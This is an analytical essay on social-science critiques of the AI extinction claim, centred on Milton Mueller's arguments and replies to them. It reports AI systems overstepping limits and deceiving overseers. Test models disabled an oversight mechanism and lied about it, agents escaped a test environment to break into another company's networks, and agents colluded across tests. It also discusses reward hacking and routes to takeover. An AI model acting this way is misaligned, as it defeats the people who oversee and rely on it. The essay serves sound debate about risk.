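# Social science critiques of the claim that AI could cause human extinction

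## The extinction claim and the fields that dispute it

Leading AI researchers, and the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems, have warned that advanced AI could kill all humans. In most versions of this extinction claim, the AI first escapes human control. Some political economists, sociologists, historians and scholars of technology reject the claim or give it little weight, often because they think the people who make it understand machines far better than they understand society. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said in a Georgia Tech news item of January 2026 that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". He argued that they focus on AI's mechanisms, are overwhelmed by its success, and are bad at placing it in its social and historical context.

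Mueller came to AI from the study of internet governance. According to his university profile, Georgia Tech's *Milton L Mueller*, he studies the political economy of information and communication, and in 2004 he co-founded the Internet Governance Project, a policy analysis centre. Much of his work concerns the system of names and numbers that lets computers find one another online. In a 2025 book on the subject, he wrote that it "seemed small and technical" and "turned out to be very big and political". In an interview excerpted by Georgia Tech, he recalled that the engineers who built the internet "really resented it" once conflicts over power and wealth arose. The charge therefore rests on about four decades of watching one technical profession run into politics. It is less clear how far that experience applies to a claim about extinction. In a *Journal of Cyber Policy* paper of December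 2025, Mueller argues that the idea of an all-powerful general AI is an illusion.

### The steps of the claim

The extinction claim is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. Somebody builds very capable AI.
2. The AI pursues goals that nobody intended.
3. It gains enough power to resist correction.
4. Society fails to stop it.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a more careful version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would get them. Second, there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Third, it is much harder to make systems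 that never seek power in unintended ways than to make ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power on a scale that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Existential risk includes the risk of human extinction and of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For example, people could survive but lose control of their future for good. Carlsmith's estimate is for this wider category. He put the risk at about 5% in 2021, raised it to above 10% in May 2022, and called the original estimate highly unstable.

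Each of his premises assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. The same goes for the four-step version:

P(extinction by this route) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If every step is a coin toss, the product is about 6%. If every step is nine-tenths likely, it is about 66%. People who differ only moderately on each link can therefore end up very far apart on the conclusion, and it matters a good deal which link a critic is attacking.

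### From Good to the one-sentence statement

The worry is as old as the field. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing saying in 1951 that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". The standard argument for why machines might get so far ahead came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is now called recursive self-improvement. Good thought somebody would probably build the first ultraintelligent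 machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also thought human survival depended on building one early, whereas others later used his argument to warn that such a machine could cause human extinction.

Good's reasoning supports the first link but does little to support the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) supplied the middle of the argument by defending two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind or sensible. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as survival and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal.

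His 2014 book *Superintelligence* joined these theses to Good's intelligence explosion. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, states the central thesis that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of such an explosion. It adds the premise that a superintelligence would have the power to bring the earth's resources, including humans, under its control. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine without malice whose goal is to make paper clips. As Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells it, the machine takes resources from everything else, works out that people will want to switch it off, and fights them because being switched off would mean fewer paper clips.

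The claim reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, which made it easy to sign. The signatures are therefore evidence of concern, but not evidence for any particular step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

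### AGI, alignment and reward hacking

Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what most writers now call superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. But the term is used loosely, and the news item on Mueller's research equates AGI with an all-powerful, fully autonomous "superintelligence". Someone can deny that AGI is possible in this sense without denying that it is possible in the sense Bengio and colleagues use, and some of the dispute is over this difference in definition.

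Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. It can fail in at least two ways. Developers may reward the wrong behavior because the measure they can write down only approximates what they want. Or the system may learn the wrong goal even when the measure is good. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that was trained to collect a coin which always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

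Reward hacking belongs with the first kind of failure, because the system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. The standard example is a boat-race video game in which an agent trained to collect points learned to circle around collecting them instead of trying to win. Mueller and Brookings both use this example but draw opposite lessons. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller sees a glitch in the reward structure and argues that computer scientists can reprogram a machine when it does something wrong. Brookings argues that the glitch is contained only because the system is narrow, and that it could be disastrous in a generally intelligent one. They disagree about whether people will notice the error in time and still be able to correct it (steps 3 and 4). Such errors have become harder to notice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety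 Research Priorities* (2026) lists reward hacking in safety tests as a leading concern among the people who build those tests, since a test result is less trustworthy when the system has gamed the test.

### What the two fields study

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. Political economy examines how power, money and institutions such as property law, firms and states shape one another, and therefore who builds, pays for and gains from a technology. Mueller draws on both. An older Georgia Tech profile lists STS and institutional economics among his tools.

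Both fields hold that a technology's effects can't be predicted from its specifications alone. If a model could draft contracts as well as a good lawyer, an STS scholar would ask which firms adopt it, how lawyers adapt it to their existing routines, and what courts will accept. A political economist would ask who is liable for a bad clause and whether the savings go to the client, the firm or the company that owns the model. The answers could differ between two countries using identical software. Philip Agre wrote in *Internet Research* that every social setting takes hold of its computers "in its own distinctive way", but he added that a computer's design limits the range of uses and interpretations open to people. Critics of the extinction claim tend to rely on the first point. They usually call the opposite error technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic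 and determines social change.

Political economists are also suspicious of the predictions themselves, because forecasts of very powerful AI come largely from companies that need to raise money. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats claims about AGI's transformative effects as central to a sales pitch for investment. The claims may still be true, but this is a reason to check them independently.

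The fourth link in the chain is plainly about institutions, and the first is partly so, because building very capable AI takes capital and permission. Even the third has a social side. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what its operators authorise it to do. People decide all of that, often under competitive pressure, and social scientists have a strong claim to expertise in such decisions.

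The dispute does not split neatly by discipline. Economists and political scientists signed the 2023 statement, according to the Center for AI Safety. The prominent computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible, and its senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson.

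### Two separate questions

Do technologists misjudge society? And is extinction unlikely? Mueller's charge answers the first, and people often hear it as an answer to the second.

A chemist might warn that a storage tank above a town could burst and kill everyone below. She knows tanks but has no feel for politics, so she assumes the council will order repairs as soon as it reads her report, and she puts the danger at one in a hundred. But the plant pays a third of the town's taxes, and the council ignores the report. She badly misjudged society, and as a result she underestimated the danger.

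The chain of probabilities illustrates the same point. Suppose a technologist puts all four steps at one-half, for a total of about 6%, and a social scientist then shows that the fourth figure is wrong. The total drops to about 1% if institutions are stronger than the technologist thought and society would fail only one time in ten, but rises to about 11% if they are weaker and society would fail nine times in ten. Showing that the figure is wrong doesn't establish whether it is too high or too low. That requires an argument about how institutions behave when a dangerous technology makes money.

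The charge that computer scientists judge society poorly can be used more modestly, to discount their testimony. Someone who believes the extinction claim mainly because famous computer scientists signed a statement should believe it less if the charge is true, but would still have no estimate of the risk.

Extinction could also be unlikely even if technologists understood society perfectly well. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues for doubting the extinction claim without questioning their social judgement. He separates three claims that people tend to confuse: that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third implies catastrophe, and he finds that the leading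 arguments do not establish it. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Thorstad seems right that an AI system would not necessarily pursue something ruthlessly just because it is useful. His evidence that AI systems will have scruples is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best, whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question may be a poor guide to what it does when it has a task to finish. In one laboratory test that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so.

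### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has passed some of the limits that critics cite. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, but lacked the sustained autonomy that loss of control would require. As of December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites several documents from that year, including an independent assessment, published in November by the evaluation group METR, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In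 mathematics, AI's notable achievement in 2025 was gold-medal performance on Olympiad problems. It has since solved some of the most famous open problems, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with a proof made with AI. Agents have also broken into other companies' computer systems this year, and methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. Mueller's journal paper, dated December 2025, came out before most of these developments.

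## Mueller's argument that artificial general intelligence is a myth

Mueller set out his case in a white paper, *The Myth of AGI* (2024), and then in a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He attributes the extinction claim to three connected fallacies: that machines can have general intelligence, that they have goals, desires and a will to survive of their own, and that superior calculating ability would give them unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

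Mueller needs only one of these three fallacies to be real and serious, so anyone defending the extinction claim has to answer him on all three. If no machine can be generally capable, there is nothing to fear. A generally capable machine that had no goals of its own would do no harm unless somebody told it to. One that had goals but could not gain control of any resources could cause only minor trouble.

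### Whether a machine can train itself to be general

A machine-learning system improves by comparing its results with a measure of success and adjusting itself. A chess program can teach itself by playing millions of games against itself because the rules determine who wins. Mueller argues that this kind of self-training always needs a fixed measure, and that general intelligence doesn't come with one. If he is right, Good's chain of machines designing better machines is missing an early step, in which a person decides what the machines should be better at.

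Mueller also complains that nobody agrees on how to define AGI or the human intelligence it would match or surpass. Many AI researchers share this complaint. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, by a co-author of a paper against treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, calls the concept ill-defined. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly.

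But training on a fixed measure can produce broad skills. Developers first train a language model on a single measure, how well it predicts the next piece of text, and the resulting model can write code, translate and discuss contract law. Predicting text well takes some grasp of its subject. Developers then train the model further on tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Neither measure captures general intelligence, but training on both has produced systems that are useful for a very wide range of work.

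The extinction claim doesn't need generality in the philosophical sense either. Carlsmith's first premise requires only superiority at the tasks that confer power, so a machine could be very bad at comforting a child and still satisfy it. The lack of an agreed definition of "AGI" is therefore a real problem for forecasts about it, because it makes them hard to test, but it has little effect on the danger.

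Some of the statements about what machines can't do have become less plausible. In its January 2026 account of the research, Georgia Tech acknowledged that AI outdoes people at rapid calculation but said this doesn't make it creative or capable of complex problem-solving. AI's mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that claim. Mueller could reply that a fixed measure is unusually easy to find in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not. That reply is fair for mathematics but less convincing for AI research, where success is much harder to score and AI now does a growing share of the work at the leading labs.

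If every system has to train on a measure that a person wrote down, every system is open to reward hacking, which doesn't help Mueller's case.

### The boat, the contract and the child

Mueller's boat race example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives no points for progress around the course, only for hitting targets laid out along it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that designers often add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, and that these can change which strategy is best.

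Mueller argues that the boat did what its score rewarded, and that seeing a rebellious mind in it is anthropomorphism. He compares misaligned AI to tax laws with loopholes, contracts that fail to mention something that later happens, and children who obey the letter of an instruction. In each case, people notice the gap, amend the rule and try again. He told Georgia Tech that "alignment gaps happen in all kinds of contexts, not just AI".

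Mueller's comparison with contracts is a good one, but alignment researchers made it before him. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics, set it out at length in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. People who write contracts can't foresee every circumstance, find some terms too costly to draft, and leave out things that no court could verify. Designers of AI rewards face much the same limits, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) also took up the parallel. This work counts against the charge that computer scientists pay no attention to social science, at least if the charge is meant to apply to all of them.

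Economics also offers more specific advice than "amend and try again". When an employer can measure only one part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, which is why it can be wise to pay teachers a salary instead of a bonus for test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a fast arrival but not courtesy to other drivers, so they may need to reward speed less than they could.

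Yet they find the comparison much less reassuring than Mueller does. Suppose a firm pays a mover for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts, reputation and manners fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. The authors conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to let machines draw on outside norms in the same way. Part of that problem has become easier, because a language model in 2026 can reliably predict that people will object to a broken vase. But a machine can predict this without being bound by the norm, and it has no obvious counterpart to the mover's fear of losing her job.

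Feedback works only if somebody notices the error, still has the power to correct it, and survives the first mistake. These conditions nearly always hold for tax laws and children. Whether they would hold for a very capable AI is in dispute, so Mueller can't infer from the comparison that they would. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that predicts its designer will rewrite its reward and withholds information to keep the original one. They attribute such behaviour to systems more advanced than those of 2018. Mueller states that no scheming or reward hacking had appeared in production systems.

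### Goals without feelings

Mueller's complaint about anthropomorphism is a fair criticism of much science fiction, but it is much less effective against Bostrom, who makes the same complaint. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) calls anthropomorphizing "a most fecund source of misconceptions" about superintelligence, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) begins with a section on how to avoid it.

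The argument for self-preservation is that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for it by staying in operation. It therefore has a reason to keep itself running even if it places no value on its own survival, just as a chess program protects its queen without having any attachment to it. Bostrom avoids calling this a "drive" because the word suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, but file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want.

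Mueller can still dispute Bostrom's starting assumption of an agent with a definite, long-term goal. Bostrom doesn't show that training produces such an agent, and a system with a jumble of weak, short-lived tendencies might never act as his argument predicts. Whether trained systems have such goals is an empirical question, and raising it is a better objection than observing that machines aren't alive.

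The word "autonomous" is similarly ambiguous. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller holds that AI always works toward a goal that people set, as when someone types a prompt, and so doesn't act autonomously. But an agent can be autonomous in choosing its ultimate goals, or only in choosing how to reach the goals it has, and the extinction claim requires only the second kind of autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking tests of hacking skill escaped their testing environment and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) records that no human knew of this or approved it. Nothing suggests that the agents invented a purpose of their own. People had given them a task, and they chose unauthorised means of doing it, so the incident would still have happened even if Mueller is entirely right about where goals come from.

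### What rising prices do to a paperclip maker

In Bostrom's 2003 version of the paperclip story, the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Mueller objects that the machine would need steel, electricity and land, which other people also want. As it bought more of them, their prices would rise until another paperclip was no longer worth what it cost.

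This is how an ordinary manufacturer behaves. It values paperclips for the money they bring in, so it stops when a clip costs more to make than it sells for. It would also stop if it ran out of money, whatever it valued. But suppose the agent's objective is simply the number of clips, N, and it has a budget B and faces a price p per clip. The most it can have is

N = B / p

With a million dollars, the agent can buy 100 million clips at one cent each, or 20 million at five cents. Mueller is right that scarcity limits the outcome, but it doesn't change the agent's aim. The agent spends all its money on clips at either price, because there's nothing else it would rather have. At five cents, an extra dollar still buys 20 clips, so the agent still has a reason to look for more money.

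A higher price can even lead such an agent to steal steel instead of buying it. Suppose that getting the steel by fraud or hacking would cost it the equivalent of three cents a clip, allowing for the risk of capture. It would then steal whenever the market price was above three cents. Business people face the same temptation, but many resist it because they care about the law and their neighbours, and the rest because they don't want to go to prison. An agent that values only paperclips lacks the first motive, and punishment deters it only as far as it means fewer clips. So the market restrains the agent only while somebody can enforce property rights against it, and Mueller needs a separate argument that somebody always could.

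Bostrom also considers an agent with a more modest goal, making just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count, though each check would be worth less than the last. His condition is that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent. That condition would probably matter a good deal, because an agent that alarms its neighbours puts its 32 paperclips at risk. Mueller's economic argument seems to me stronger against limited goals like this one than against the unlimited goal he discusses.

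Bostrom also accepts more of the economic argument than his critics usually notice. He writes that agents without cheap means of acquiring resources may often find expansion not worth the investment, and that the same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power. He predicts unlimited expansion only for a superintelligence with no significant rivals. He and Mueller therefore disagree mostly about how an agent that starts as one buyer among many could reach a position where it no longer has to pay.

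### Effectors, energy, money and rivals

The third fallacy Mueller identifies is about that transition. To act on the world, a system needs robots, vehicles or other equipment that can move things, as well as energy, money and some way of dealing with rivals that want the same resources. A data centre on its own can't repair its cooling system or mine copper.

Mueller criticizes a passage in which Bostrom writes that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. The criticism has some force, because the passage takes the nanotechnology as given and leaves out who would build the factory. Including poverty is even odder, since it persists in rich countries where many clever people have plans to end it but there is no agreement about who should pay.

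Bostrom's paper describes one route that needs no machinery. A superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to release it. He cites preliminary experimental evidence, but the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ran that experiment with a person playing the machine. The result is therefore some evidence of how persuadable people are, but very little evidence about AI.

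People can serve as effectors, and so can other people's equipment. Someone can hire a workshop with a bank account instead of owning a lathe, or operate a pump from another continent with the right password. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a superintelligence might gain power like this: trading on financial markets, spreading persuasive content, impersonating people, and exploiting unknown flaws in the software that runs infrastructure. These possibilities follow from the paper's definition of superintelligence, and the paper doesn't estimate how well any of them would work.

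The July incident supports both sides. The agents reached another company's systems through networks, without robots. But the Foundation for American Innovation notes that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. They kept running on chips and electricity that OpenAI could switch off. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that agents in separate testing environments had been leaving messages for one another since May and helping one another complete the tests, so it would be unwise to assume that AI agents will always restrain each other. But this is weak evidence that systems built by competing companies or hostile states would cooperate.

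### How much the laws of physics rule out

Georgia Tech's account adds that basic laws of physics, such as limits on how much a machine can compute, would prevent a super AI. One such limit is easy to calculate. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

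A gigawatt, or 10⁹ joules a second, is a realistic amount of power to consider. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre it tracks had about 1,037 megawatts of computing power capacity in November, somewhat more than the 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. One gigawatt permits at most

10⁹ / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ erasures a second

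Present chips use far more energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that one low-precision arithmetic operation uses about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules), enough to erase about 50 million bits at that minimum. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could become some 50,000 times more efficient before they reached the limit. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), a computer can in principle avoid the limit by using logically reversible steps, whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs, although this requires special circuits.

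This ceiling would constrain the extinction scenario only if it lay below the amount of computing an AI needs to outmanoeuvre people. That is very hard to believe, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt would power 50 million brains. Mueller is right that physics rules out a literally all-powerful machine, but the usual definition of superintelligence requires only a machine far more capable than the best humans, which physics doesn't rule out.

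The practical limits are much tighter. A gigawatt data centre needs a power supply, cooling, chips from a small number of factories, and staff. All of these take time to put in place, and people can see it happening. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but so far people have approved and paid for every doubling.

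### Checkpoints along the way

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (*Noema* magazine, July 2023) that any path to extinction by a rogue AI passes a series of natural checkpoints at which people could intervene. They call such an extinction very unlikely but not impossible. Unlike Mueller, they grant for the sake of argument that somebody might build a superintelligence.

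They note that one species has driven another to extinction by competing for its resources, hunting it, or altering its environment. An AI does not compete with people for resources, they argue, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. It can't hunt anybody unless somebody gives it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how people choose to power it. Before an AI could do without humans, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction and the supply chains that connect them. Robotics lags well behind software, so this would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to reconsider. Until then, a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humans because they keep it running.

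To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives, they mention the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species. The example does undermine the idea that the smarter species always wins, but it also counts against their argument, because it shows that something can cause a mass extinction without hunting anything, and without hostility or intent.

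The dependence argument is stronger. Depending on people would give a superintelligence a reason to keep them alive until automation is complete, but not a reason to obey them. Richards and colleagues also consider that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose to counter this with training and software, as people now do with phishing. That seems sensible against today's scams, but they don't claim to know whether it would work against something much more persuasive than any human.

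In Swoboda and colleagues' formal reconstruction, the argument is that a superintelligence must pass several checkpoints to become a threat, that people have an opportunity to intervene at each one, and that people can therefore prevent the threat. They count five checkpoints: building the system at all, giving up control of the resources it depends on, automating the economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and retaining the ability to shut it down. They also quote a shorter version from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one".

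Their answer divides the checkpoints by whether they come before or after a superintelligence exists. Afterwards, they think, it is too late. A superintelligence could earn or steal resources, hack into weapons systems, keep copies of itself in many places, and make itself so necessary to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. Beforehand, intervention is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. New abilities in AI models have often surprised their developers. And when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined it. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for that institute.)

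The second half of this answer is better than the first. Swoboda and colleagues base their account of what happens afterwards largely on the definition of superintelligence, arguing that a system better than people at everything will find a way. This gives too little weight to chip factories, which even a very persuasive system could not build overnight. Their point about recognition and cooperation does not need that assumption. It is a claim about how companies behave under competitive pressure, which social scientists are well placed to judge. The record is more mixed now than it was in 2023. In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) noted in September that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its AI training, so a company can use a checkpoint, at least briefly and after an alarm.

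Several checkpoints give less protection if they fail for the same reasons. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a single cause, such as fear of falling behind a competitor, defeats all of them whenever it defeats one, the chance is 20%. The argument from checkpoints is persuasive only if the true chance is much closer to 0.03%, and Richards and colleagues give little reason to think it is.

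### Weather control and rules by sector

Mueller's paper uses the example of weather control, which helps show what he would have governments do. Suppose an AI system could steer rain. Rain that relieves a drought in one valley might flood another. Somebody would have to decide who gets the rain, who compensates the flooded farmers and what happens when a storm crosses a border. Knowing how the software works would not answer these questions. On Mueller's approach, the rules should be about the weather, and hydrologists, insurers and diplomats should help write them. Governments agreed a treaty against the hostile use of environmental modification in the 1970s, and the treaty made no reference to AI.

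He would treat other uses in the same way. Copyright law would deal with AI companies scraping text and images from the web. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration, the drug companies it regulates and the medical profession can oversee what AI does. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, goes further and rejects "AI" as a useful name for what is to be governed, because that is really a worldwide digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software. The paper's conference abstract adds that every problem people attribute to AI arose earlier, as the internet and other computing developed. From this he concludes that general rules for AI would either be unworkable or centralise a great deal of power. *The Myth of AGI* likewise warns that belief in existential risk encourages governments to take control of the whole digital ecosystem, harming competition and innovation.

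Most of the positive arguments for sector rules hold even if Mueller is wrong about all three fallacies. A hospital needs somebody who understands medicine to approve a diagnostic system, whether or not superintelligence is possible. Existing agencies have expertise and legal powers that a new AI regulator would take years to acquire. The concentration of power that worries him would still be a drawback of any general regime, even one worth having.

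Mueller's case against general rules is weaker, because it depends on the dangers arising in particular uses. The July agents were still being tested inside the company that made them, and nobody had yet put them to a use that a sector regulator would oversee. Computer crime law covers break-ins, but mostly after they have happened. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI’s Rogue Agent Isn’t Alignment* gives a reading of the incident close to Mueller's own. It argues that earlier attacks also spread through trusted software and shared components, and that AI speeds up this pattern without changing it, so AI governance and internet governance can no longer remain separate. That supports his view that AI belongs to a larger digital ecosystem, but it is hard to reconcile with dividing the rules by sector, since an agent moving through that ecosystem crosses from one sector to another.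 Sector rules are also likely to be weakest in defence, and Mueller himself warns about military rivalry.

His demand for a mechanism also still stands. Anyone who predicts that AI will take over should be able to explain where it gets its electricity, who repairs its chips, and why its owners, its competitors and the police fail to stop it. In his early papers, Bostrom answered some of these questions with nanotechnology. Networks and persuasion are more plausible answers, and the events of 2026 have made the first concrete. But neither yet explains how a system would keep itself running without human help.

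## Do extinction scenarios treat technology as an independent force?

Mueller's demand for a mechanism belongs to an older complaint in STS, that people who predict what a technology will do tend to leave out those who build it, buy it and keep it running. This error is called technological determinism, a term that covers two independent claims. One is that technology develops by its own logic, so that each invention leads to the next regardless of what people want. The other is that a technology, once it exists, determines what kind of society people live in. Someone could reject the first claim about motorways, because governments chose to build them, and still think that motorways emptied town centres.

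Good's intelligence explosion looks like an example of both claims, because each machine designs the next and people play no part after the first step.

### Winner on technology out of control

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why so many writers feared that technology had escaped its makers' control, and he thought they had noticed something real. People build a large system for some purpose, come to depend on it, and then adjust their purposes to what the system can do. Winner called this reverse adaptation, and it doesn't require a machine with a will. A hospital might buy booking software that assumes fifteen-minute appointments, and years later its doctors might regard fifteen minutes as the natural length of a consultation, although nobody decided that it should be.

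In Winner's sense, technology is out of control when people carry out every action but nobody directs the overall course. The extinction claim usually means that a machine acts by itself, so the standard reply to Winner's generation doesn't apply as well. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, summarised that reply in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. According to that reply, anyone who examines history closely finds only people with interests and ideas, and no "machine" making decisions. This is reasonable for the railways but much less convincing for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because no person had chosen the break-in.

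Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* notes that critics counted Winner's book among the works whose determinism the evidence didn't support. The best known of the critics' case studies is about bicycles.

### How the bicycle got its shape

*The social shaping of technology* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) collects work against the idea that people can welcome or protest against technological change but can't fundamentally alter it. Its contributors argue that social context fundamentally affects the design of technology as well as its uses.

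The bicycle case comes from Pinch and Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). In the 1870s the usual bicycle had an enormous front wheel with the pedals fixed to it, so a bigger wheel meant more speed. Its riders were "young men of means and nerve" who wanted it for sport. Other people saw it differently. By convention, women rode only tricycles, and in 1885 a magazine advised a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some villagers threw stones at cyclists or pushed sticks into their wheels. Pinch and Bijker call each such set of people a relevant social group, whose members share a view of what the object is and therefore of what is wrong with it.

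The air tyre shows how these groups settled a design. Dunlop and its other supporters meant it to reduce vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public found it ugly and laughed at the "sausage tyre", and sporting cyclists on high wheels did not regard vibration as a problem. The crowd also laughed when a racing bicycle was fitted with air tyres, until it outpaced all its rivals. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start, and after a short time no serious racer would compete without air tyres. The sceptics accepted the tyre because it made bicycles faster, though they never came to care about vibration.

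Pinch and Bijker date the invention of the modern "safety bicycle" to the period from 1879 to 1898. By 1898, everyone took low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond frame and air tyres for granted. They stress that this outcome was not logically necessary. Cyclists could have argued that speed mattered less than other things, or that a racetrack was a poor test of a machine for ordinary roads.

That account is persuasive about who chose the test. But once racers had accepted the test, they had very little choice about the tyre, because anyone who kept the old kind lost. The bicycle is therefore evidence for both social shaping and the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes.

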